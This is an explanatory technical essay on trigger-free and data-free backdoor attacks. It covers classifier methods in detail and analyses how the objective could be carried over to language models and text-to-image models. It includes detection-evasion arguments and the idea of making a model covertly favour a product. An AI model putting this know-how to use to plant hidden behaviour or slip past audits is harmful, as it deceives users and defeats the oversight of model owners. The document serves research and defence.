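# Extending trigger-free and data-free backdoor attacks to language models and text-to-image models

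## What is a backdoor, and what do trigger-free and data-free mean?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, and even specialists find it hard to work out from the weights. This makes backdoors possible. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a network that otherwise works normally.

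Much of the early work on backdoors concerned image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The attacker added a visible mark to some training pictures, gave those pictures a false label, and later activated the backdoor by showing the trained network the same mark. This requires access to the training data, and the mark may reveal the attack. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier backdoor that needs neither an added mark nor the victim model's training data. Researchers use "trigger-free" and "data-free" to mean quite different things, so we need to clarify both terms before asking whether the idea carries over to language models, which write text, or to text-to-image models, which draw pictures from written prompts.

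### A patch in the corner of a picture

The textbook example of a backdoor uses a classifier for handwritten digits, which takes a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels and outputs one of ten digits. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, used such a network with a planted rule that it should output "zero" whenever a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels sits in the lower right corner, whatever the picture shows. White pixels elsewhere should not affect the output. The patch is an explicit trigger, a pattern that someone adds to an input to activate the backdoor. It covers 9 of 784 pixels, and a tester who does not know about it has little reason to try it.

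In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) credit a work called BadNets with introducing backdoor attacks on image classifiers. The example in BadNets was a road-sign classifier that did well on test pictures but mislabelled a stop sign bearing a simple visual mark. The backdoor could also survive retraining for a new task.

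Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, give a definition that covers more than patches. Call the set of activating inputs X*. A backdoored model performs two tasks with one set of weights:

- for an input x outside X*, it gives the correct output y;
- for an input x* inside X*, it gives the output y* that the attacker chose.

The attacker does not have to add anything to the input. X* may consist of pictures with a patch, but it may also consist of film reviews that happen to contain a certain name, or photographs of cars in a rare colour. When the activating condition lies in the natural content of the input, it is a semantic trigger, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the backdoor semantic. They also require that activating inputs that occur naturally make up only a small part of all inputs, because the correct answers for the two tasks differ on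 these inputs and the model cannot be accurate on both.

An adversarial example also makes a network err, but the attacker alters only the input, without changing the network. Some of these alterations, called universal adversarial perturbations, work on almost any image. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a patch backdoor is in one respect the weaker attack, since the attacker has to change both the model and the input. The two look similar from outside, so a small patch that makes a classifier fail may be a planted trigger, or it may exploit an existing weakness that the tester found by chance.

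Ordinary errors are also hard to tell from backdoors, because the difference lies in how the flaw got there, and the finished weights don't record that. A network that has seen cows mostly on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans. Their test team tried to keep backdoors distinct from ordinary errors by building models that were accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial examples, so that a detector could not score well just by spotting bad models. Even so, ordinary misclassifications caused false alarms throughout the programme.

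### How a backdoored model reaches its user

Training a good network from scratch is expensive, so developers publish trained ones on sites such as Hugging Face. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, which is one whose weights are public. Wang and colleagues describe an attack on a face-recognition network that a legitimate developer has trained and uploaded to a model market. An attacker downloads the network, fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on photographs of Alice, whom it was never meant to recognise, and uploads the altered copy. Someone installs that copy in an access-control system, and the door opens for Alice because the network misidentifies her as Candy, a registered user.

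*BackFlush* (2026) assumes the same route for language models, and Reese and colleagues make it more plausible by noting that the attacker can publish the altered copy under a name close to the original's. In *Lethe*, which presents a method for removing backdoors from language models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead consider a user who hires a dishonest outside company to do the fine-tuning. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's scenario, the attacker only slips malicious code into a training library and never sees the data or the resulting model. The hired company has the user's data, but a stranger who re-uploads a public model usually has only the weights, so an attack that needs no training data is very useful to that stranger.

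Reese and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most publicly known backdoor cases were academic demonstrations or fairly crude attempts. Running the programme's detectors on models from public repositories had turned up no coordinated attack. They did not take this as proof of safety, and it is weak evidence because the same report describes how those detectors lose power on large models.

An attacker can insert a backdoor in two main ways. The first is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds chosen examples to the data on which somebody trains a model. A small amount can be enough. Reese and colleagues cite success with 1% of the training data in one setting and 0.005% in another. The second is to change the weights directly, which requires write access to the model but no influence over its original training. Direct changes range from further training, as in the Alice case, to computing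 new weights without any training. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* did the latter by giving language models the weights of other networks and a written instruction, a procedure called weight-space programming. In the digit classifier, changing six weights was enough. An attack can also combine both methods, as when someone downloads a model and fine-tunes it on poisoned examples.

(A third possibility is to tamper with the network's architecture, the layout of its layers. Reese and colleagues left this aside because a buyer can compare the layout with the published design.)

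### Measuring a backdoor

Attack success rate is the share of activating inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. Clean performance is how well the backdoored model does on ordinary inputs, which for a classifier is its accuracy. An attacker wants both to be high. Clean performance matters because an owner would notice a model that had become worse at its job (Khilar, 2026, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*). *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* adds a false positive rate, the share of trigger-less inputs from outside the target class that the model puts in the target class.

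Testing whether a backdoor works takes more than one number. Suppose a digit classifier is tested on 10,000 pictures, of which 1,000 are zeros. It classifies 9,800 correctly before the attack and 9,750 afterwards, so its clean accuracy falls from 98% to 97.5%. The tester then adds the patch to the 9,000 pictures that are not zeros, and the network labels 8,820 of them "zero", an attack success rate of 98%. Without the patch, it labels 45 of the same 9,000 pictures "zero", a false positive rate of 0.5%. This network has a working backdoor, whereas a broken network that labels every picture "zero" would have an attack success rate of 100%, but also a false positive rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%.

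The success rate excludes zeros because the network should classify them as zero anyway. It also helps to run the triggered inputs through the untouched model, since it will misclassify some of them as the target class even without the backdoor.

In work on detection, "false positive" also means a clean model that a detector wrongly flags. Khilar reports that one correction to a detector reduced these false positives from two of six clean models to none. The two rates are unrelated, and "no false positives" in a paper may refer to either.

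### What "trigger-free" can mean

Wang and colleagues call their 2024 attack trigger-free because nobody has to add a pattern to the input. Alice only has to appear in front of the camera. But the backdoor still has a condition, Alice's face, which is a semantic trigger in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's terms. The system should still reject other unregistered people. A tester would measure the success rate on new photographs of Alice and the false positives on photographs of those other people.

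Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020), in *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, use "triggerless" in a different sense. Their attack relies on dropout, a technique that switches off some of a network's units at random, usually during training only. The attacker makes the network output a target class whenever a chosen set of units is switched off during use. The backdoor is activated by this state of the running network, so the input needs no change and no particular content.

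*Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) uses the term even more loosely, calling its attack triggerless although software transforms each input before the model receives it. Its point is that nobody planted the weakness during training, because the transformation exploits biases that a deployed model already has. In the ordinary sense of the words, the transformation is a trigger, and the attack arguably involves no backdoor.

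For language models, Chen and colleagues sort attacks into three groups. A single-trigger attack depends on one fixed token sequence or pattern. A multi-trigger attack activates only when several pieces are present together. An attack they call "triggerless" activates under a covert condition, such as the topic of a request, its sentence structure or its writing style. One of their examples is a model that behaves as if it had received a hidden extra instruction whenever a request concerns a certain politician.

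Other papers describe the same kinds of attack as having triggers. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) classifies style and syntax as "implicit triggers", and *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists syntax, style and meaning as trigger types alongside characters and words. The number of "triggerless" attacks therefore depends on which paper's definition is used, even when the papers agree on the facts. The grouping in *Lethe* also hides a practical difference between style and topic triggers. A style trigger leaves no odd word for a filter to catch, but someone still has to phrase the request in that style, whereas an innocent user can set off a topic trigger. *ConfGuard* (2025) mainly divides backdoors into those the attacker activates and those that use common words, so that ordinary users activate them unknowingly and become the victims.

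The definition of a trigger is loose. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model, and others whose trigger is split across a conversation.

On the most literal reading, a trigger-free attack changes the model's behaviour unconditionally. For example, a language model might be altered so that every answer slightly favours one company's products. None of the definitions above covers this case, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's restriction excludes it because every input would activate the backdoor. A success rate also means little here unless the tester knows how the model behaved before the change, since there are no inactive inputs to compare against. It seems best to use "trigger-free" for any attack without an explicit trigger, and to check in each case whether a semantic trigger remains or the change is unconditional.

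### What "data-free" can mean

In Wang and colleagues' attack, "data-free" means that the attacker is assumed to have neither the victim model's training data nor other data with the same distribution. The attacker does have photographs of Alice and fine-tunes the model on them. They also tested whether auxiliary datasets improve the attack.

*DFB* (2023) also uses "data-free" to mean that the attacker has no access to the training set, but its attacker must know the target class. *DarkFed* (2024) concerns federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model without pooling their data. Its attacker uses a substitute dataset, either pictures scraped from the web or points drawn from random noise. Substitutes can be easy to obtain and unrelated to the model's real task, but the attacker is still training on data.

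*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* comes much closer to the literal meaning. While the language model edits the weights, it receives no examples of the task and may not run the target network or compute gradients, the quantities that determine which way training moves each weight. The editing model could still consult the target language model's vocabulary and, for the image classifiers, look up public reference material. Test data was used only afterwards, to check whether the edit had worked.

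The strict claim is much stronger than the loose one. Almost anyone can carry out an attack that needs a few hundred scraped pictures, so the looser sense often matters more for judging the threat. An attack that is data-free in the strict sense is the more surprising scientific result, because it implies that the weights alone hold enough information to plant the behaviour. Defenders also use "data-free" loosely. Khilar's detector needs "no data" and never runs the suspect model, but it does run the original model the suspect came from, and it needs a handful of clean fine-tuned versions for comparison.

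### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The small model that Khilar used for most experiments has 49,152 tokens in its vocabulary. The model turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers add information from earlier positions to each vector, so in "The capital of Peru is" the vector for "is" can include information from both "capital" and "Peru". Other layers transform each vector separately. At the end, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In this example, most of the probability should fall on "Lima". The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce a long answer.

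Training uses the same prediction task. Chen and colleagues give the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the context, yₜ is the actual token at position t, and P is the probability the model assigned to it. If the model gave "Lima" a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds about 2.3. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probabilities of the tokens in the training text. If an attacker has added texts in which a certain phrase precedes a certain kind of answer, training also makes that kind of answer more likely after the phrase.

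In Khilar's test case, the clean model answers questions about capitals correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. The poisoned model does the same unless the question starts with a trigger phrase, in which case it agrees with the user. The attack success rate here is the share of triggered questions on which the model repeats the user's error, and a working backdoor brings it close to 100%.

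### How a text-to-image model turns a prompt into a picture

Most text-to-image models in the backdoor literature are diffusion models. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in these models, describes image generation as w = M(y, ε), where the model M takes a prompt y and random noise ε and returns an image w. The same prompt with different noise gives a different image.

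Training begins with real captioned images. The procedure mixes an image x₀ with random noise in varying proportions:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The picture is almost intact when aₜ is near 1 and almost pure noise when aₜ is near 0. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and has to estimate the added noise ε. To generate a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, removes part of the estimated noise, and repeats this for a few dozen steps until a picture emerges. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the image, and a separate decoder produces the pixels at the end.

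The prompt enters by way of the text encoder, a language network that turns the prompt's tokens into vectors. These reach the image through cross-attention layers inside the denoising network. Each region of the half-finished image supplies a query vector, and each prompt token supplies a key and a value, both computed from the token's vector by multiplying it with a matrix of weights. The layer compares queries with keys to decide how much each token should count in each region, then adds up the values in those proportions:

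output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the comparison scores into weights that sum to one. For the prompt "a dog on a red sofa", the image regions where the animal is forming rely mostly on the vector for "dog" at every denoising step. If someone alters the text encoder so that "dog" yields the vector for "cat", or alters the matrices that compute keys and values to the same effect, the model draws a cat even if the rest of the network is unchanged.

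An image has no single correct label, so attack success and clean performance are harder to measure. Lin and colleagues use GPT-4o, a second AI model, to answer yes-or-no questions about each picture. In their example, the prompt asks for a furry cat in an orange suitcase, and the picture shows both, but the cat is not inside the suitcase. GPT-4o answers yes to four of five questions, so the clean accuracy is 80%. If the backdoor is meant to turn pictures black and white, they ask one more question to check whether it worked. They also measure how much of the rest of the prompt the picture follows when the backdoor is active, since a picture that ignored it would immediately look wrong to the user.

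## How does the original attack on image classifiers work?

To get Alice admitted as Candy, Wang and colleagues start with a trained network that computes a probability for each registered name and returns the most probable one. We can picture all possible photographs as points on a map, with one region for each name. Wang and colleagues stretch Candy's region until it includes photographs of Alice, and try to leave the other borders unchanged.

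The attacker can easily stretch the region, but keeping the other borders in place is hard. The attacker has no photographs of Candy or anyone else on the list, and so cannot check during training whether those borders move.

### The four parts of the objective

The attacker keeps one untouched copy of the network for reference and fine-tunes a second copy. Training adjusts the second copy's weights to make this sum small:

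L = L(attack) + α · L(distillation) + β · L(attention) + L(weights)

Each of the first three terms is a sum over Alice's photographs, and the fourth depends on how much the weights have changed. The constants α and β set how much the second and third terms count.

The attack loss is −log p, as in the training of language models, except that p is now the probability that the altered network gives to "Candy" for a photograph of Alice. If this is the only loss term, the network can minimize it by answering "Candy" to everything, because every training photograph carries that label. Wang and colleagues warn that plain fine-tuning tends to produce such a network. They say this happens because, in the last layer, training updates only the weights leading to the target class. That isn't quite right for an ordinary classifier, whose probabilities must sum to one, since training also pushes the other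 names' scores down. Either way, the network loses what it had learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023) measured how severe forgetting can be in *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*. They trained a patch trigger into two classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 classes, using unrelated pictures of faces and no safeguard against forgetting. The classifiers then assigned almost every picture with the patch to the target class, but their accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from about 81% and 71% to 0.1%, no better than random guessing.

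The other three terms in Wang and colleagues' objective are there to prevent this. The distillation loss compares the outputs of the two copies. Knowledge distillation is normally a way to train a small network to imitate a large one, and here the untouched network is the teacher and the altered one the student. For each photograph, the loss is

L(distillation) = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

where qₖ is the probability the original network gives to name k and pₖ the probability the altered one gives. (Both come from scores that the attacker first divides by a constant called the temperature, which evens out the probabilities.) The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. A full set of probabilities is more informative than a single name, because it also records which registered people Alice resembles, and by how much.

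The attacker has only Alice's photographs to distil on, and the attack has to change how those same photographs are classified. Suppose the list has three names, and the original network gives one photograph of Alice 50% for Bob, 30% for Dana and 20% for Candy. The attack loss is smallest at 100% for Candy, and the distillation loss is smallest at the original percentages. If the two terms count equally and we ignore the rest of the objective, the best compromise is 60% for Candy, 25% for Bob and 15% for Dana, so the attack works on this photograph. If distillation counts five times as much, the best compromise is about 33% for Candy and 42% for Bob, so the door system identifies Alice as Bob. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, more weight on distillation preserved ordinary accuracy better, but too much sharply reduced the attack success rate. They attribute this partly to using the same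 images for both terms.

Distilling on Alice's photographs has another weakness, which the paper doesn't discuss. Wang and colleagues describe the distillation term as keeping the network consistent on benign inputs, but it never compares the two copies of the network on a benign input. It protects Bob and Dana only indirectly, to the extent that the network uses the same features for their faces as for Alice's.

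The attention loss compares where in the picture the evidence for a prediction lies. Two networks can give the same answer for different reasons, for instance one from the eyes and another from the hairline, and matching their outputs would not reveal the difference. To locate the evidence, Wang and colleagues use an existing tool called Grad-CAM. A convolutional layer, the usual building block of image classifiers, produces many feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording where some visual pattern appears. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the score for a chosen class responds to each feature map Aₖ, averages this over the grid to get a single number cₖ, and combines the maps:

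attention map = ReLU(Σₖ cₖ Aₖ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so only regions that count in favour of the class remain. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" is high over the cat and the map for "dog" is high over the dog. These maps are unrelated to the attention layers of a language model. The loss takes both networks' maps for the class that the original network ranks highest, scales them to the same overall size, and adds up the differences between them. If that class is Bob, the loss keeps the evidence for "Bob" in the same place but puts little constraint on the evidence for Candy, so it probably conflicts with the attack less than distillation does.

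The last term acts on the weights directly. It comes from elastic weight consolidation, a method for teaching a network a new task without erasing an old one:

L(weights) = (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (new weightᵢ − old weightᵢ)²

Fᵢ estimates how important weight i is to the old task, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. Moving a weight with an importance of 4 by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving a weight with an importance of 1 by 0.2, so training mostly changes weights that matter little to the old task. To estimate a weight's importance, the attacker takes the label that the original network predicts for a picture, computes how strongly the loss for that label depends on the weight, squares the result and averages over pictures. Wang and colleagues found that a very weak penalty significantly reduced the altered network's accuracy, while a very strong one reduced the attack success rate.

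The method usually estimates importance on data from the old task, but the attacker has no such data and uses Alice's photographs again. A weight that matters a lot for telling Bob from Dana but hardly affects the output for Alice therefore gets a low importance, and the penalty does little to stop it from changing. The harm may be limited, because training on Alice's photographs changes such a weight only slightly anyway. The weights most at risk have a modest effect on the output for Alice and a large effect on the output for someone else.

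### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets, training the victim network on only some of the classes in each. They kept 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures; the 20 people with the most pictures in FaceScrub, a set of 48,579 photographs of 530 people; and nine of the ten digits in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The omitted classes apparently supplied the malicious images, so the MNIST network, for example, would have to learn to classify the omitted digit as one of the other nine. They used 80% of the malicious images to plant the backdoor and the other 20% to test it.

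The victim models' accuracy before the attack was 63.1% on CIFAR-100, 82.2% on FaceScrub and 98.7% on MNIST. The attack took 137, 85 and 113 seconds respectively on a single consumer graphics card, so anyone with a gaming computer could run it. The networks are small by current standards, though, so these times are weak evidence of how much computation an attack on a large model would need.

The paper shows the success rates only in a bar chart and describes them as relatively high. Wang and colleagues count the attack as complete if its success rate is comparable to the victim's accuracy on ordinary pictures. They did not aim for the near-perfect rates common in work on triggers, because a network memorises a fixed patch much more easily than a varied set of photographs. By their standard, an attack could count as complete even if it failed on nearly one in five photographs for the FaceScrub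 network, or more than one in three for the CIFAR-100 network. These failures may not matter much at a door, where Alice can try again.

They measure the damage to ordinary behaviour by counting the test pictures on which the original and altered networks disagree. This count, which they call the accuracy gap, is stricter than a difference in accuracy. If the attack corrects ten errors and introduces ten new ones, accuracy stays the same, but the count is twenty.

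Wang and colleagues also tested the attack with an auxiliary dataset. The attacker uses Alice's photographs for the attack loss and the extra images for distillation and attention matching, so these objectives no longer conflict. This improved both the success rate and ordinary accuracy on FaceScrub but made almost no difference on CIFAR-100. They attribute this to the variety of CIFAR-100, because faces resemble one another, whereas a picture of an unrelated object provides little information about how the network handles the classes it was trained on. The FaceScrub result probably overstates what a real attacker would gain, because the auxiliary photographs came from FaceScrub itself, although the attack had not used them elsewhere. Faces collected from the web would be a worse match.

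Model inversion needs no outside pictures. The attacker starts from an arbitrary image, picks a registered name such as Bob, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the probability the original network gives to "Bob". The result usually looks nothing like a photograph of Bob, but it contains features the network associates with him, so it can stand in for his photographs in the distillation loss. Model inversion also improved the attack on FaceScrub, which is the paper's most interesting result for the data-free claim because it suggests that the weights alone can supply some of what the training data would have provided.

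It is unclear how far this scales. Wang and colleagues inverted a network with 20 names. Lv and colleagues cite an earlier attack that took 5,000 minutes to reconstruct training data from a much larger face-recognition network, and note that this kind of reconstruction works only for classifiers.

### Claims the paper does not test

Wang and colleagues argue that their attack evades defences that look for triggers, but they did not test it against any defence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) again claim that the attack is stealthy in *无需触发器与辅助数据集的模型后门攻击*, the version published in the Chinese journal *Scientia Sinica Informationis*, but their abstract mentions no such test.

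The argument is plausible for some defences. Februus uses Grad-CAM to find the region that contributes most to a prediction, then cuts it out and fills in the gap, assuming the region contains a trigger. In a photograph of Alice that region is presumably her face, as it is in a photograph of anyone else, so the defence has nothing unusual to find. Neural Cleanse relies on trigger inversion. For each class, it searches for a small pattern that pushes any picture into that class, and it raises an alarm if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest. This attack plants no such pattern, but stretching Candy's region could make it easier to reach from elsewhere too, and only an experiment would show whether the search picks that up.

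Neither method checks the weights for unusual changes, and an owner who still has the original network could compare the two copies. Wang and colleagues seem to expect the weights to reveal the attack, since they plan to defend against it by analysing the parameters with elastic weight consolidation.

A more basic gap is that the paper reports success rates, accuracy gaps and running times, but none of these covers unregistered people other than the chosen one. A network that labelled every stranger as Candy could score well on all three. The FaceScrub network also has only 20 possible answers, and the paper describes no rule for rejecting a face. Without such a rule, the network gives every stranger a registered name even before the attack. A real access system would need a way to turn people away, such as a minimum probability, and the experiments don't show whether Alice would pass that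 check while other strangers failed it. They show that an attacker can choose which name a new face receives, which is less than the story about the door implies.

It is also hard to know what the attention loss adds, because Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the distillation loss and of the weight penalty but reported no such test for the attention loss.

The trigger-free part of the attack is less new than the title suggests, because Alice's face is a semantic trigger. Wang and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes semantic backdoors activated by green flowers or by racing stripes on a car. Their attack differs in that Alice belongs to none of the classes the network was built for, whereas a striped car is still a car. The attacker also works on a finished network without its training data, which is the more important contribution.

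### Two data-free attacks that keep a trigger

In 2023, Lv and colleagues had already attacked trained networks without their training data, using a patch as the trigger. Their attacker collects substitute pictures, which can be unrelated to the victim's task, adds the patch to some of them, and fine-tunes the network with two losses. One loss links the patch to the target class. The other again uses distillation to keep the network's outputs on the unpatched pictures close to those of the original network, but here the attack does not need to reclassify those pictures.

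They argue that unrelated pictures are good enough because the network learns to link the patch to the target class and treats the rest of the picture as noise. This reasoning requires a trigger that can be pasted onto any background, so it does not transfer directly to Alice, whose face is the content of the picture.

The results are much better documented than in the 2024 paper. Using substitute data based on celebrity photographs, the attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeded on every triggered picture and lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points. On a large face-recognition network, it again succeeded every time and lowered accuracy by 1.86 points. Lv and colleagues also went beyond image classification, attacking a version of the language model GPT-2 that sorted film reviews into two classes. The success rate reached 100%. (With only two classes, the untouched model already put 51%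 of the triggered reviews in the target class.) They also made an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it, return an ankle boot whenever the patch was present. Similarly, they made a captioning model give a fixed caption, though less exactly.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, they tested several defences. Neural Cleanse flagged four of eight backdoored networks. MNTD, which trains a separate classifier to recognise backdoored networks, caught 43.75% of 256. Februus cut the attack success rate from 99% to 43%, but it also cut ordinary accuracy from 90% to 47%, which made the network useless. Even a backdoor with a visible patch often went undetected, so removing the trigger may not be the only way to avoid detection. Some of the defences were already several years old, and the tests used small image networks, so the figures don't show how well current detectors perform.

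This attack still needs data, but not the victim's. *DF-LoGiT* (2026), a later paper on backdoors in vision transformers (image networks built from attention layers), groups it with methods that depend on surrogate data or optimisation. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) removed that dependence with an attack called DFBA. DFBA changes a few weights directly, without any images or training, so it is data-free in the strict sense.

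DFBA modifies one neuron, or computing unit, in each layer before the output so that these neurons form a chain. The first neuron activates only when the pixels in one area closely match the trigger. The following neurons amplify its signal, and the last one raises the score of the target class and lowers all the others. On ordinary pictures, the chain outputs zero. Cao and colleagues report that the attack succeeds 100% of the time on all their datasets and models and reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 3%.

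They also claim to prove that several kinds of defence cannot detect or remove the backdoor. The proofs compare the backdoored network with a pruned copy, which has no backdoor because the neurons of the chain are deleted. If a picture does not activate the chain, both networks give the same output and have the same gradients with respect to the input, which measure how the output would respond to small changes in the picture. A detector that uses only outputs or only these gradients therefore gives the same result for both networks, provided none of its test pictures activates the chain. Fine-tuning on clean pictures also leaves the chain intact, because training changes a weight only if the weight affects the output, and an inactive neuron has no effect.

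These results are sound if the defender never feeds the network an input that activates the chain. Cao and colleagues call this a mild assumption, and it is for ordinary photographs, because few of them will match the trigger by chance. It is less clearly mild for a defender who deliberately searches through unusual inputs. The detection guarantees also don't cover a defender who inspects the weights. Such a defender could notice the chain, because it is unusual for each neuron to depend on a single neuron in the previous layer, and comparing the file with the original would immediately reveal the changed weights. Cao and colleagues also supported the theory with experiments, and report that DFBA got past six defences, including Neural Cleanse and MNTD.

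DFBA needs no data because its trigger is a fixed pattern that a single neuron can check pixel by pixel. No fixed set of pixel values identifies Alice, because her face varies with the angle, the light and her expression. To recognise her, an attacker has to use features that the network computes in its deeper layers, and Wang and colleagues find those features by training on her photographs. Of the three attacks, only theirs drops the explicit trigger, and it needs pictures of the person it lets in.

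Wang and colleagues end their 2024 paper with a plan to apply the attack to other tasks and models, "such as LLM and text-to-image models". They do not explain how. Their attack loss requires a fixed list of classes, which models that generate text or images do not have.

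## What changes when the model generates text or images?

A face classifier with 20 names has 20 possible answers, while a language model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens can write about 10⁴⁶⁹ different 100-token answers. Those answers have no predefined classes, so any part of Wang and colleagues' objective that refers to a class needs a replacement. The parts that only compare two copies of a network are easier to reuse.

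Brief literature searches found no paper that applies the full objective, without an explicit trigger, to a language model or a text-to-image model, though one may exist. The closest match, *Beyond the False Trade-off* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), combines an attack loss, distillation and weight importance in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight text-to-image model. It uses no attention loss, and its backdoors respond to explicit triggers (look-alike characters, added phrases or a switch from active to passive voice).

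### The objective, piece by piece

The table is an analysis of how the attack could carry over. Nobody appears to have tested all the pieces together.

| Piece of the classifier attack | Language model | Text-to-image model |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | A kind of answer, such as one that recommends a certain product, in any wording | A kind of picture, such as one with a cat in place of a dog or with an added logo |
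| Attack loss | Token-by-token loss on example answers that show the behaviour | Distance from what the original model produces for a different prompt |
| Distillation | Match the original's next-token probabilities on ordinary text | Match the original's output, or its prompt vectors, on ordinary prompts |
| Attention maps | No direct counterpart | Cross-attention maps, which link each word to regions of the picture |
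| Weight importance | Same formula, but 28 GB of values for 7 billion weights | Same formula, and much cheaper if only the text encoder changes |
| Measure of success | A keyword search, a second model or a person judges each answer | An image classifier, or a model that answers questions about the picture |

The classifier's target is hard to replace in a language model. The classifier's attack loss is −log p for the single answer "Candy", whereas a language model's loss scores one particular wording at a time. If the example answer is "Acme makes the best kettles", training rewards those words in that order, and other ways of praising Acme may remain unlikely. An attacker can settle for one fixed sentence, but Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *MEGen* that fixed outputs weaken the model's ability to generate text and are unlikely to persuade a user. To make the model praise Acme in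 varied ways, the attacker needs varied examples and has to hope that the model learns what they have in common.

A text-to-image model makes this easier, because the original model can draw the target picture. Lin and colleagues fit many attacks into one general formula. When the attacker's goal is to change what a prompt means, its attack term is

L(attack) = ‖M′(y, ε) − M(y*, ε)‖²

Here M is the original model, M′ the altered one, ε the noise, y an activating prompt, and y* a prompt for the picture the attacker wants. Suppose y is "a dog on a red sofa" and y* is "a cat on a red sofa". Training pushes M′, when given the dog prompt, to produce the picture that M would generate from the same noise for the cat prompt. Unlike Wang and colleagues, who needed photographs of Alice, the attacker needs no photographs of cats. The attacker would still need pictures of a person or logo that the original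 model can't generate.

### Distilling on the model's own output

Wang and colleagues had to distil on Alice's photographs because they had no others, and model inversion gave them only crude substitutes. An attacker who downloads a language model can run it and collect the text it generates. This text may include some of the training data. *ConfGuard* cites earlier work in which a language model was extremely likely to reproduce a text that had appeared 359 times in its training set. A text-to-image model can likewise generate images for any list of prompts, which the attacker can write or have a language model write.

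This makes the missing training data matter less. It also removes a weakness of the classifier attack, whose distillation term never compares the two copies on an ordinary input. But the samples still cover only what someone asks for, so if every sample is an English conversation, distillation does little to protect the model's Portuguese or its ability to write code.

The results in *Beyond the False Trade-off* suggest that distillation greatly helps preserve how the text encoder represents ordinary prompts. Lu and colleagues attacked two versions of Stable Diffusion that they had adapted to anime and photorealistic styles with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They compared the prompt vectors of the original and altered text encoders by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. After training on the attack loss alone, the similarity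 on ordinary prompts was 0.21 for the anime version and 0.18 for the photorealistic one. With distillation, it was about 0.95 for both, and the attack still succeeded every time. They used ordinary prompts to distill the text encoder, which requires no images.

The distillation term also conflicts less with the attack term when the two use different inputs. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) provides indirect evidence from the reverse case, where a clean student model learns from a backdoored teacher. Several existing language-model backdoors did not reliably pass to the student when the training texts contained no triggers, because those texts carry no information about the backdoor. By the same reasoning, training the backdoored model to match the clean original on ordinary text should do little to weaken a backdoor that ordinary text never activates.

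A semantic trigger weakens this argument. If the trigger is a certain politician, some ordinary text will mention that politician, and distillation on those passages will work against the attack, as it did on Alice's photographs. The attacker also has to keep the change from spreading to similar politicians, because distillation on unrelated text does not confine it to one.

### Attention maps and weight importance

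Grad-CAM highlights the parts of a picture that support one class. A language model has no single class score, and its attention layers produce many maps. The 7-billion-weight Llama 2 that Qiu and colleagues used has 32 layers with 32 attention maps each, or 1,024 maps for every text. An attacker could match them all, but it is unclear whether this would preserve the reasons for an answer.

Cross-attention maps in a text-to-image model are closer to the original idea, but Lin and colleagues found that they can look normal while the content is wrong. In a backdoor that replaces dogs with cats, each word still had its own distinct map, but the region for "dog" contained a cat. When a different backdoor made the model draw one fixed image, the maps for all the words became similar. Matching the maps might therefore help keep objects in place, but it would not determine what those objects are.

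The formula for weight importance carries over unchanged, but large models need much more memory. The method stores one value per weight, so at four bytes each a model with 7 billion weights needs 28 GB, compared with less than 0.1 GB for the FaceScrub network, which has about 21 million weights. The two copies of the language model take another 14 GB each at two bytes per weight, which brings the total to 56 GB before training begins. The graphics card that Wang and colleagues used has 24 GB. Anyone who can rent larger hardware can get around this limit, so it rules out few serious attackers. The attack also needs less memory if the attacker changes only part of the model, as Lu and colleagues did. Qiu and colleagues avoided most of the computation needed for training by using model editing, which changes a small set of weights.

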